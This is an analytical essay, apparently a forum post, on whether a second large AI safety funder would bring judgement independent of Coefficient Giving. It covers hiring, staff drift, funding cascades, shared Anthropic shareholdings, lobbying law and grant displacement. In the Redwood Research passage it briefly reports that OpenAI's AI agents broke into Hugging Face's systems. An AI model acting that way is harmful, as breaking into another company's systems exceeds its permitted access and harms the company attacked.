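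Some candidates withdraw after seeing the test because they realise they don't want that kind of work. Zealley thinks this is good because it saves everyone time. But these withdrawals also remove people who might have done the job differently, such as someone who would rather spend a week visiting grantees than write a long memo about them.

The $5,000 referral reward probably widens the pool of candidates less than it seems to. Anyone, including people outside Coefficient Giving, can claim it by recommending someone the organisation then hires. But those who know about the reward mostly follow the organisation already, and they will tend to recommend friends and colleagues. Recruiters also ask a network of well-connected people for suggestions, which has the same drawback.

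The expression of interest form widens the pool of candidates by letting people submit a CV at any time, even if they don't match a current vacancy. Zealley reported that the team had reviewed over 2,500 of these forms that year. Several employees first came to the organisation's attention this way, and it has occasionally created a new role for a strong candidate. But the form only brings in people who have heard of Coefficient Giving, and its staff still decide whom to contact.

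Two full-time recruiters make the most direct attempt to widen the pool by looking for people from more varied backgrounds. In 2025 members of the recruiting team went to conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India. Zealley also wants to reach economists with doctorates who never look for work outside universities, because they are likely to be good at estimating cost-effectiveness. Hiring them would bring in new people to apply a method that Coefficient Giving already uses. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) notes that demographic characteristics are only weakly related to psychological attributes. Even recruits from new countries may therefore judge projects in familiar ways.

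The test matters as much as the search. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates share the staff's main beliefs about AI safety and 20 don't. Of those who share the beliefs, 20 per cent pass the test, but only 5 per cent of the others do, because the graders tend to mistake disagreement for poor judgement. So 16 people who share the beliefs pass, along with one who doesn't.

| Candidates who share the staff's beliefs | Share among those who pass the present test | Share if the test passes both groups equally |
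|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 94% | 80% |
| 60 of 100 | 86% | 60% |

Recruiters could work hard to double the number of dissenters in the applicant pool and still hire a more uniform group than they would by fixing the hiring test. A second foundation could ask people from outside its field to grade part of each test, and could exchange anonymous answers with Coefficient Giving to see whether the two staffs rank the same candidates highest.

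Jackson and Chung report that diversity at work can increase innovation and improve strategic decisions, but can also increase conflict and staff turnover. Some founders accept variety among employees but not on the board. Lewars says about half of his early hires at Ultra Philanthropy, his advisory firm, came from outside effective altruism, but he insists that board members share his values because the firm may influence very large sums. He adds that people can share those values without belonging to the movement.

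### How reputation changes who applies

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that talented people find a field with several large funders more attractive than one with a "party line". He offers no data, but reputation does affect some applicants. Scott Alexander wrote in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post that he had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply, mainly because organisations say they desperately need people and then reject all of the thousands who apply. Those friends might apply to a foundation with a different hiring record.

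Billsberry's own study gives a reason for doubt. He compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers. Once he allowed for the type of work people wanted, applicants' values were no closer to those of their chosen company than were the values of other people looking for similar work. He suggests that applicants choose familiar, nearby employers. In an experiment reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, people who preferred one of two organisations were also similar to those who preferred the other, except in their need for achievement.

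Reputation may matter more for a foundation with a well-known view of AI than for a water company, since few people join a water company for its philosophy. But familiarity surely matters too. Zealley says that many people who could be excellent hires have never heard of Coefficient Giving, or would never think of working for a funder. A second foundation that was well known among, say, insurance regulators could attract different staff even if its philosophy were the same.

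Reputation probably affects grant applicants more, because an application that reaches a full investigation takes them about 20 hours. A group that thinks it has a one in four chance can expect to spend 80 hours for each grant it wins. At one in fifty, it would spend 1,000 hours, and most small groups would stop trying. Low expectations can then become self-fulfilling, because few people apply and the grantmakers conclude that good proposals are scarce. This may have happened with right-of-centre AI policy work.

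Applicants' beliefs about what a foundation will fund can affect who applies, even if those beliefs are wrong. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives. A group that wants tougher rules for Anthropic might read this and not apply, even if the grantmakers would have liked its proposal. Two foundations with identical staff could therefore fund different grantees because different people applied.

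### How fast two foundations could drift apart

A simple model gives a feel for the speed. It is only an illustration, with made-up inputs. Let s be the share of judgement that two foundations have in common at the start, t the share of the new foundation's staff that it replaces each year, and c the share of judgement that the replacements have in common with the older foundation. Then

common share after k years = c + (s − c)(1 − t)^k

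Each year the foundation replaces a fraction t of its staff with people whose common share is c, so the gap between the foundation's common share and c shrinks by a fraction t. If the common share starts at s = 0.9, with c at 0.4 and t at 0.2, it falls to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 after one year and to about 0.56 after five.

| | Start | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
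| Basic case | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Slower turnover (t = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Replacements more like the old staff (c = 0.8) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Different staff from the start (s = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The common share can be treated, very loosely, as the correlation between two funders' decisions. In the earlier example, one funder accepts 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. With a second funder and a common share of 0.9, the two together would fund only 62 per cent of good projects. After five years of drift, with a common share of 0.56, they would fund about 70 per cent of good projects, but also 27 per cent of bad ones.

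The basic case is probably optimistic about the newcomers. It assumes that they keep their own views, though people who spend years in the same meetings learn from one another. It also assumes that the foundation keeps hiring people who differ greatly from its current staff, while Schneider's theory predicts that it will hire people similar to them. If each year's recruits had a common share 0.1 below that of the existing staff, the foundation's overall share would fall by 0.02 a year and would still be 0.8 after five years.

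Growth could make the change much faster. If the foundation doubles its staff in a year, newcomers make up half the staff, which has the same effect as a t of 0.5. Two such years would reduce the common share to about 0.53. A young foundation therefore has an unusual chance to become different, if the original ten don't choose all the newcomers by their own standards.

Even five years may be too long for many AI safety funders. Lewars writes that many people in and around the leading AI companies expect extremely capable AI within a few years. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (July 2026) argues that this expectation and AI wealth now influence budgets even for malaria nets. If a funder thinks the next three years matter most and spends the same amount at the start of each, the common share in the basic case averages 0.81 across its grants, so most of the money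 would go out while the foundations still thought alike. For donors with this view, hiring different people at the beginning makes more sense than waiting for turnover. In the table, starting at 0.6 gives the same result after one year as the basic case gives after five.

### Forces that make foundations alike

The model also leaves out everything that makes organisations more alike. The classic account of this is *The iron cage revisited*, a 1983 essay by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, later reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000). They argue that once organisations form an established field, people who sensibly try to improve their own organisation tend to make it more like the others.

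Some of the pressure is coercive, because organisations must satisfy the law and their funders. Two American foundations have to follow the same tax rules, so their lawyers will probably recommend similar contracts and limits on political work. Other pressure comes from imitation. When nobody can tell which methods work, managers copy an organisation that looks successful. A new foundation with no record could reasonably borrow Coefficient Giving's application forms and its way of scoring projects, and would adopt many of its assumptions in doing so. Pressure also comes from professional norms, which people pick up from colleagues in other organisations and from shared training, such as the MATS grantmaking fellowship.

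DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow more alike where resources are centralised, goals are unclear and methods are uncertain. AI safety funding meets all three conditions. A malaria charity can count deaths, but an AI safety funder may wait years to learn whether a research programme made AI any safer, and even then may not be sure.

Funders can also copy one another's grants, especially those of the largest funder. Copying can be sensible for each funder and still bad for the field, as economists have shown with models of "information cascades", which Zollman (2025) reviews in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. In these models, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose but not what they knew.

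Suppose fifteen funders consider the same research group in turn. Each investigates it and reaches the right conclusion 70 per cent of the time. If the first two give money, the third should too, even if its own investigation was discouraging, because two good reports outweigh one bad one. The same is true for every later funder, so the later investigations cost just as much but don't affect the result. If funders trust their own investigation whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong decision about 16 per cent of the time. If all fifteen had investigated separately and voted, the majority would have been wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

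Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, according to Zollman. Some participants stick to their own evidence, which helps those who come after them. A funder with very strong evidence of its own can also break a cascade, although people in experiments don't always do so when they could.

Conformity is a bigger problem when everyone looks to the same organisation. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model by Mohseni and Williams in which people want both to be right and to agree with those around them. In the model, people's stated opinions carried especially little information when everyone was linked to one central person. People were more likely to say what they thought when each had only a few connections. Coefficient Giving holds a similar central position in AI safety funding, so if ten smaller funders endorse one of its grantees,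 their endorsements may provide much less evidence than ten independent judgements would.

### When sharing results ends a disagreement too early

Funders could avoid cascades by sharing their evidence as well as their decisions. But even honest sharing can lead a group to the wrong answer. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

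Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. If the four researchers share their results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. These are all below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again and they never discover the mistake. This would happen 16 per cent of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56, and she would have run another test, which might have shown that the new treatment was better.

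Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each researcher heard only from two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, but they took much longer. With less communication, a run of unlucky results discouraged only a few people, and the others kept trying the new treatment until better evidence arrived.

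Funders are often in a similar position, because they learn little about a research approach unless somebody pays for it. Two foundations might each back a team working on an unusual way of training safe AI, and both teams might have a disappointing first year. If the foundations compare notes at once, both may stop funding the work, but if they wait, the more enthusiastic one may fund a second year.

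However, the advantage of less communication depends heavily on the model's settings, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports later simulations in which groups settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them on harder problems and with every member connected to every other. AI safety research probably counts as a hard problem, because early results are weak evidence of whether a method will work on much more capable systems. That makes Zollman's warning relevant, but nobody can tell from these models how often funders would abandon a good approach too soon.

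*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes some evidence from real science, in research on published claims about how drugs affect genes. Scientists with denser ties to one another used less diverse methods, and claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments weren't independent. These findings are correlations, and the communities may have differed in other ways.

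Funders still need to talk to each other, because sharing information is also a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but the timing could depend on the kind of information. If a project might do irreversible harm, or a founder has misused money, other funders need to know before they make a grant. For an ordinary research project, each foundation could write down its own assessment before asking what the others think, and keep to its planned grant length even if another funder loses patience. Such patience is harder to justify if timelines are short. In Zollman's simulations the more reliable groups were also slower, and a funder that expects only three useful years may prefer a quick answer that is slightly more likely to be wrong.

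### The same people under different rules

Two foundations can also get different work from similar people by funding them on different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding academic biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a project described in advance, reviews it sooner and is less forgiving at renewal.

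Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, and looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number in the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more and produced more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before the appointment.

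The study wasn't randomised, so HHMI may have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work, for reasons that don't appear in their earlier records. An appointment also brings generous funding and prestige, so the results can't be attributed to the freedom to fail alone. And everyone in the study was already an exceptional scientist, while many AI safety grantees are just starting out.

Even if only part of the effect came from the rules, a second foundation staffed entirely by Coefficient Giving's former grantmakers could still encourage riskier work by promising researchers several years of money and a lenient first review. Some would probably attempt it. The foundation could offer these terms from its first day, without waiting for its staff to change. A donor who expects advanced AI soon may not want to promise five years of money, but could still let grantees drop a failing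 plan and try another without applying again.

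## Separate organisations with the same donors, assets or advisers

Legal separation only means that neither organisation can give the other orders. Two foundations with different staff and grant terms may still have to cut their grants in the same month if both hold shares in the same AI company and its share price falls.

Two grantmakers' independence also depends on what they share. If they have the same donor, that person's change of mind can shrink both budgets, as can a fall in the price of shares that both hold. If they take advice from the same people, one bad recommendation misleads both. Two private foundations also face the same tax rules on lobbying. If both grantmakers get their money from the same AI company, neither is a neutral funder for a group that wants to investigate that company.

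Four AI safety funders are linked to early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led the company's first large funding round, announced in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, who later co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The four funders handled about 86 per cent of the 2025 AI safety funding counted in the August 2026 digest. The investors may have since sold some or all of their shares.

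AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved his Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* can't show whether that nonprofit was Good Ventures, because they stop at June 2024. They also give only the foundation's total assets at that date, $7.94 billion, without listing individual investments. Good Ventures may therefore hold a large amount of Anthropic stock or none.

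The table scores the main funders on each kind of independence. It includes Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, which could become a large funder but has not announced any grants.

| Funder | Has its own source of money | Free of AI company shares | Own people choose or recommend grants | Can pay for lobbying | Free of ties to an AI company it may have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | yes | unknown | yes | partly, depending on the donor | partly |
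| Longview Philanthropy | yes, many clients | unknown | yes | partly, depending on the donor | unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | yes | no | yes | very little | no |
| Macroscopic Ventures | unknown | unknown | yes | unknown | partly |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | yes | unknown | yes | unknown | partly |
| Schmidt Sciences | yes | unknown | yes | unknown | partly |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | yes | no | unknown | no, by Anthropic's own promise | no |

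"Partly" in the last column means that the funder or one of its main donors invested in Anthropic in 2021. The funders look most separate in the columns that outsiders can easily check. Nobody can properly score the column on shares until funders publish what they and their main donors hold.

### The new fortunes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. Several large sums for charity depend on the share price.

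| Money | Estimated value | When it can move | Promised to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November | no timetable | nothing specific |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | mostly from spring 2027 | each employee decides |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | follows the pledges | nothing specific |
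| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | mostly within a year of listing, if they choose | nothing specific |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | has begun giving | an unspecified part of $25 billion |

Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the total, into the Public Benefit Fund. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Its seven founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity, but the company describes these pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

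The share price has since moved a lot. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and touched $75.61 on 24 November. The Public Benefit Fund's stake was worth about $94 billion at the first price and $64 billion at the second. The difference is some 55 times what all the funders in the digest gave to AI safety in 2025. By 4 December the shares had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026), and the stake was worth about $78 billion.

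The fund is also designed to grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. If the price rose 50 per cent to $124.50 and the board used this option, the fund would own 7 per cent of the company, worth about $148 billion, and its value would have more than doubled.

None of the Anthropic money is pledged to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's safety research will stay in-house because it has commercial value. It says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI. According to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge in an essay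 partly about the danger of extreme wealth concentration. Employees have their own interests too. Fore's *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (2026) reports that a group of AI workers gave that sum to help farm animals after a popular podcast discussed the animals.

The OpenAI Foundation has been more specific. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", but did not say how much would go to each. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26 per cent. The digest's $250 million forecast for the foundation's 2026 giving is about 0.2 per cent of the value of that stake.

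Even a small share of these fortunes would change the field. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund's value on 23 November was $740 million, more than the $554 million that AI safety received in 2025. But large fortunes often take a long time to reach grantees. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few tech executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Employees can also leave shares in a donor-advised fund indefinitely, because the law sets no minimum payout for these accounts.

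### When one share price supports several budgets

Suppose two foundations each have $10 billion, half of it in one AI company's shares and half in investments that keep their value. Each gives away 5 per cent of its assets a year, so together they give $1 billion. If the shares fall by 60 per cent, each foundation loses $3 billion and cuts its annual giving from $500 million to $350 million. Grantees lose $300 million a year, the same amount they would lose if a single $20 billion foundation had divided its assets in the same way.

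Suppose each company's shares have a 10 per cent chance of such a fall in a year. The second foundation could hold shares in a different company.

| The second foundation's shares | Chance that grantees lose $300 million | Chance that they lose $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI company | 10% | 0% |
| Another AI company, whose shares fall in half of the cases when the first company's do | 5% | 10% |
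| An unrelated company | 1% | 18% |

The average loss is $30 million a year in every row. But when only one foundation loses money, the other can help the grantees most at risk of closing. Holding OpenAI shares instead of Anthropic shares gives only part of this protection, because bad news about AI spending or a new law could hurt both companies.

Selling shares protects grantees more reliably. If each foundation had only 10 per cent of its assets in the AI company, the same 60 per cent fall would reduce their combined giving by $60 million instead of $300 million. Anthropic's employees and founders can't sell yet, so they all depend on the same share price. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders must wait up to a year to sell part of their shares, though strong limits on selling may end a little sooner, after the company reports its results.

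Foundations can also soften a fall by spending from reserves. If the two foundations based their giving on the average value of their assets over three years, they would each give $450 million in the first year after the fall, and grantees would have some time to adjust. Good Ventures had large reserves in June 2024, equal to about 21 years of its charitable spending at that year's rate, although Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants have grown a great deal since then.

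There is also an argument for holding AI shares, a strategy economists call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, AI companies will probably become more valuable just as safety work becomes more urgent, and a funder with their shares will have more to spend. If AI disappoints, the funder loses money when it needs less. This works only if the share price rises with the danger. After a serious AI accident, investors might sell because they expect lawsuits and strict rules, and safety funders holding the shares would lose money when they most wanted to spend it.

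Stan calls independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding will depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan's description is less accurate now than it will be if AI wealth comes to supply most of the field's new money, since Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and Asana, and Coefficient Giving could pay for Redwood before either AI company listed its shares.

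### Whether AI company money will pay for the companies' critics

Anthropic's founders think the world is safer if a careful company builds advanced AI and competes with the others on safety. Many people in AI safety disagree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The article also reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human involvement. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

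The worry is that donors from Anthropic will fund research that helps companies build AI more safely, and avoid groups that want to stop companies from building it. People who thought Anthropic made the world more dangerous mostly wouldn't have joined it, and some who came to think so have left. The remaining employees will sincerely find the case for a ban weak. If they become most of the field's donors, a campaign for a ban could lose funding even if no donor is trying to protect Anthropic's share price.

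Financial interests could make this worse, even for donors who gain nothing personally. Take a charity with $5 billion of Anthropic shares that is considering a $2 million grant to a campaign for strict AI rules. Suppose the grant raises the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points, and the law would reduce the value of the shares by 10 per cent. The law would cost the charity $500 million, so the grant has an expected cost of $50 million on top of the $2 million. A charity with no AI shares would have to consider only the $2 million. Moving shares into a nonprofit, as Tuna and Moskovitz did, removes the personal profit but leaves this conflict in place for as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares. (The numbers are invented, and most grants have no measurable effect on a company's value.)

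The conflict is larger for the OpenAI Foundation. If a critical report lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper, about five times the digest's forecast of its giving in 2026. Selling its shares wouldn't fully remove the conflict, because the foundation also appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic's founders are in a similar position. According to Sataua, each can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

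Personal ties can influence grantmaking as much as shareholdings can. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. A grantmaker may find it awkward to fund criticism of a company where a former boss works.

Some investors in AI companies have nevertheless supported those companies' critics. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and two years later signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Tallinn's is the stronger example, because a pause would have restricted the company he had invested in. A company can easily support rules that it already follows or that would burden its rivals more. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood shows that it will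 pay people who investigate OpenAI, but a harsh investigation of Anthropic would be a better test, because Coefficient Giving's donors have invested in Anthropic.

Another reply is that Anthropic has many employees, and each will decide separately. Some of them work on safety because they are afraid of what their employer is building, and former employees who left over safety may own shares too. If even 2 per cent of the $23 billion in employee pledges went to groups that oppose the company's strategy, those groups would receive $460 million before any match, a large sum for small campaign groups. The share could also be close to zero, since nobody has publicly surveyed these donors about it.

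The concern is therefore a reason to want some large funders without AI shares or close ties to AI companies, but not a good reason to refuse the new money. A group that tests AI models could accept a grant from an Anthropic employee for ordinary research and use money from other sources to examine Anthropic. It could also publish who pays for each project, and ask for grants long enough that a donor can't cut off funding over a single report.

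### New donors who follow the same advice

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half of them take part in the donation programme, their pledges average almost $9 million each before any match. The sums will be very uneven, but hundreds of people may soon be able to give more than $1 million each to AI safety. Few will have time to investigate research groups, so they will need advice. Coefficient Giving already advises more than 20 significant AI safety donors.

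The effective number of funders can be well above 1 even when one organisation's recommendations direct most of the money. Suppose Good Ventures gives $500 million a year and ten new donors give $50 million each. The effective number of donors is 1 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or about 3.6. If all ten follow Coefficient Giving's advice, as Good Ventures does, the effective number of advisers is 1. If five follow it and the other five decide for themselves, Coefficient Giving's recommendations still direct 75 per cent of the money, and the effective number of advisers is about 1.7.

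These donors can still ignore the recommendations or keep supporting a grantee after Good Ventures stops. But they give little help to an applicant Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have misjudged, because the donors may never hear of the project.

Donors with little time could still draw on different judgement by taking most of their recommendations from Coefficient Giving and giving a fifth of their money to Longview or to a regrantor whose views differ from Coefficient Giving's. If all ten donors did this with five separate advisers, $100 million a year would follow those advisers' recommendations, almost two thirds of what the seven smaller funders gave in 2025.

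### Lobbying, politics and legal form

Two funders who agree about everything sometimes can't pay for the same work, because US law treats private foundations, charities, companies and individuals very differently when they try to influence politics.

| Funder | Paying for lobbying on a new law | Spending on elections | Minimum payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | a heavy tax makes it impractical | banned | about 5% of assets a year |
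| Donor-advised fund | very restricted | banned | none |
| Company | allowed | allowed, but not direct gifts to federal candidates | none |
| Individual | allowed | allowed, with limits on gifts to candidates | none |

Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation, for example by asking a senator to vote for a bill. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can still pay for a balanced study of the bill or for comments on a regulator's draft rules. It can also give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. If a charity runs a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

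Public charities face limits too. Under the test that many of them choose, even the largest may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, whereas Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million. A second private foundation, however large, couldn't openly pay for such a campaign, but one rich individual could do so without anyone's approval. US law also bars foreign organisations, such as the Swiss Macroscopic Ventures, from spending on American elections.

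The Public Benefit Fund's legal form only partly determines what it can do. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could give in different ways. Such a company can normally pay for lobbying, but Anthropic has promised that the fund's Anthropic shares will never fund lobbying or political giving. It has made no such promise about the rest of its money. The legal form also lets the fund delay its giving. If its $74 billion belonged to a private foundation, the law would require payouts of roughly $3.7 billion a year, over six times what all of AI safety received in 2025.

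Employees must choose between these forms before they know which projects will need money. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of shares to charity brings in another $3 million from Anthropic, but can never use that money for an election campaign. An employee who keeps the shares gets no match and may owe tax on selling them, but can later support a lobbying group or a candidate. Because the match is so generous, most of the new money will probably go to charity, and groups that lobby for AI laws may stay short of funders even if research groups have plenty.

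## How much a new foundation adds once other funders respond

A donor with $1 billion for AI safety could give it to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or start a new foundation. In his 2024 post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd guessed that the money could be worth several times as much in a new foundation, but he gave no reasons. When a commenter asked how $1 billion elsewhere could be worth more than $2 billion at Open Philanthropy unless it was choosing its grants very badly, Todd answered with some arithmetic.

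He supposed that the community had about $20 billion to allocate. If a foundation with different ideas improved future decisions by 10 per cent, that would be worth $2 billion. He valued the people available to work on these problems at roughly another $10 billion. A second large funder might attract and keep more of these people, because they don't like staking their careers on a few decision-makers. A 10 per cent gain from this would be worth $1 billion.

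In Todd's last calculation, the new foundation's $1 billion equalled only 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's capital, so the foundation would need to find just one grant that Open Philanthropy had missed for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made. If the missed grants were twice as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grant, the last one it thought worth making, the $1 billion would achieve as much as another $2 billion from Open Philanthropy.

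Todd considered these routes mostly independent, so only one had to work. The 10 per cent improvement in decisions is the hardest to believe. If a foundation has a twentieth of the money and all its grants are twice as good, the value of the $20 billion rises by only 5 per cent. The rest would have to come from better grants by Open Philanthropy, which might, for instance, copy an approach the new foundation had shown to work.

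One reply was that the new foundation would have to find such grants consistently. If half its money achieved nothing, the other half would have to do four times as much good as the marginal grant. This could be feasible, since Todd thought grants often vary more than tenfold in cost-effectiveness. If one dollar in nine went to a project ten times as good as the marginal grant, and the other eight only matched it, the average would still be twice as good as the marginal grant. Overheads were another concern in the reply, since a foundation with $1 billion in assets would spend much less than that each year and couldn't afford a staff like Open Philanthropy's.

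The most serious objection was that Todd's calculation assumes the new foundation chooses last, picking the best of what is left after Open Philanthropy has made all its grants. In practice, Open Philanthropy would anticipate the new foundation's grants and change its own, so the new foundation would pay for many projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded.

Todd conceded that the missed grants would have to average twice the value, that the full benefits might require more than $1 billion, and that funders' reactions to each other would shrink the difference. He still thought a foundation of about that size could become a major funder of one cause, such as AI safety, and bring significant benefits there.

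### When one grant replaces another

Economists and forum writers have long worried about displacement, where one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same grantee and spend the money elsewhere. Suppose a research group could make good use of $1 million next year, and Coefficient Giving plans to give it $700,000. A new foundation then offers the group $600,000. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker asks the group about its other income, sees that it now needs only $400,000, and cuts the grant to that amount. Coefficient Giving then spends the spare $300,000 on its marginal grant to another project.

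The group ends up with $1 million, $300,000 more than it would have had. The other half of the new foundation's $600,000 has in effect paid for a project that Coefficient Giving chose, and that the new foundation may never have heard of or may have turned down. Displacement therefore weakens the new foundation's influence on what gets funded. It weakens the protection for grantees much less, because the group now relies on Coefficient Giving for 40 per cent of its money instead of all of it.

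A short formula gives the value of a dollar donated to the new foundation. Count a dollar in the incumbent's marginal grant as 1. Let h be the share of the new foundation's money that goes on overhead, f the share of its grants that the incumbent would have made, and v the value of a dollar in its other grants. Then

value of a new funder's dollar = (1 − h)[(1 − f)v + f]

The f at the end stands for displaced money, which goes to the incumbent's marginal grant and so is worth 1 per dollar. In the example f is 0.5. If overhead takes a tenth of the money and the extra research is twice as good as the marginal grant (v = 2), each dollar is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5) = 1.35. v would have to be about 3.4 for each dollar to be worth 2, and about 5.7 for it to be worth 3, which is about the least that "several times" can mean.

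| Share the incumbent would have funded (f) | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 3.78 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.62 |

The table holds overhead at 10 per cent. As displacement rises, the value approaches 0.9, which is what the foundation would achieve by paying its staff and giving the rest to Coefficient Giving. Displacement removes most of a brilliant foundation's advantage, but it also reduces the damage done by a foundation with poor judgement, because much of that foundation's money ends up following Coefficient Giving's judgement.

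Nobody knows what f is for AI safety, and it must vary a lot. It would be close to zero for a foundation that funded only areas Good Ventures avoids, and could be high for one that backed the best-known research groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research organisation in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. An outsider can't tell from this how much Coefficient Giving would have given if the others had given nothing. A new foundation could ask Coefficient Giving before making each large grant, though the answer might depend on what Coefficient Giving hoped the new foundation would do.

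### Are outside donors' grants really 2 to 5 times as good?

The best public evidence about v is Coefficient Giving's October 2025 estimate that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate warrants some caution because Coefficient Giving gave reasons but no calculation, and published it in an appeal for new donors.

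We can quantify one of the reasons. When a grantee accepts at most half its income from Good Ventures, each outside dollar brings in another from Good Ventures, which takes it from its marginal grant. If a dollar to this grantee is worth w times as much as a dollar to the marginal grant, the outside dollar achieves 2w − 1, because the grantee gains two dollars and the marginal grant loses one. (This is the formula with no overhead and an f of −1, since the incumbent gives more instead of less.) The result is 2 for a grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and 5 for one 3 times as good. Funding limits could therefore produce the whole range of 2 to 5 even if Good Ventures had no blind spots.

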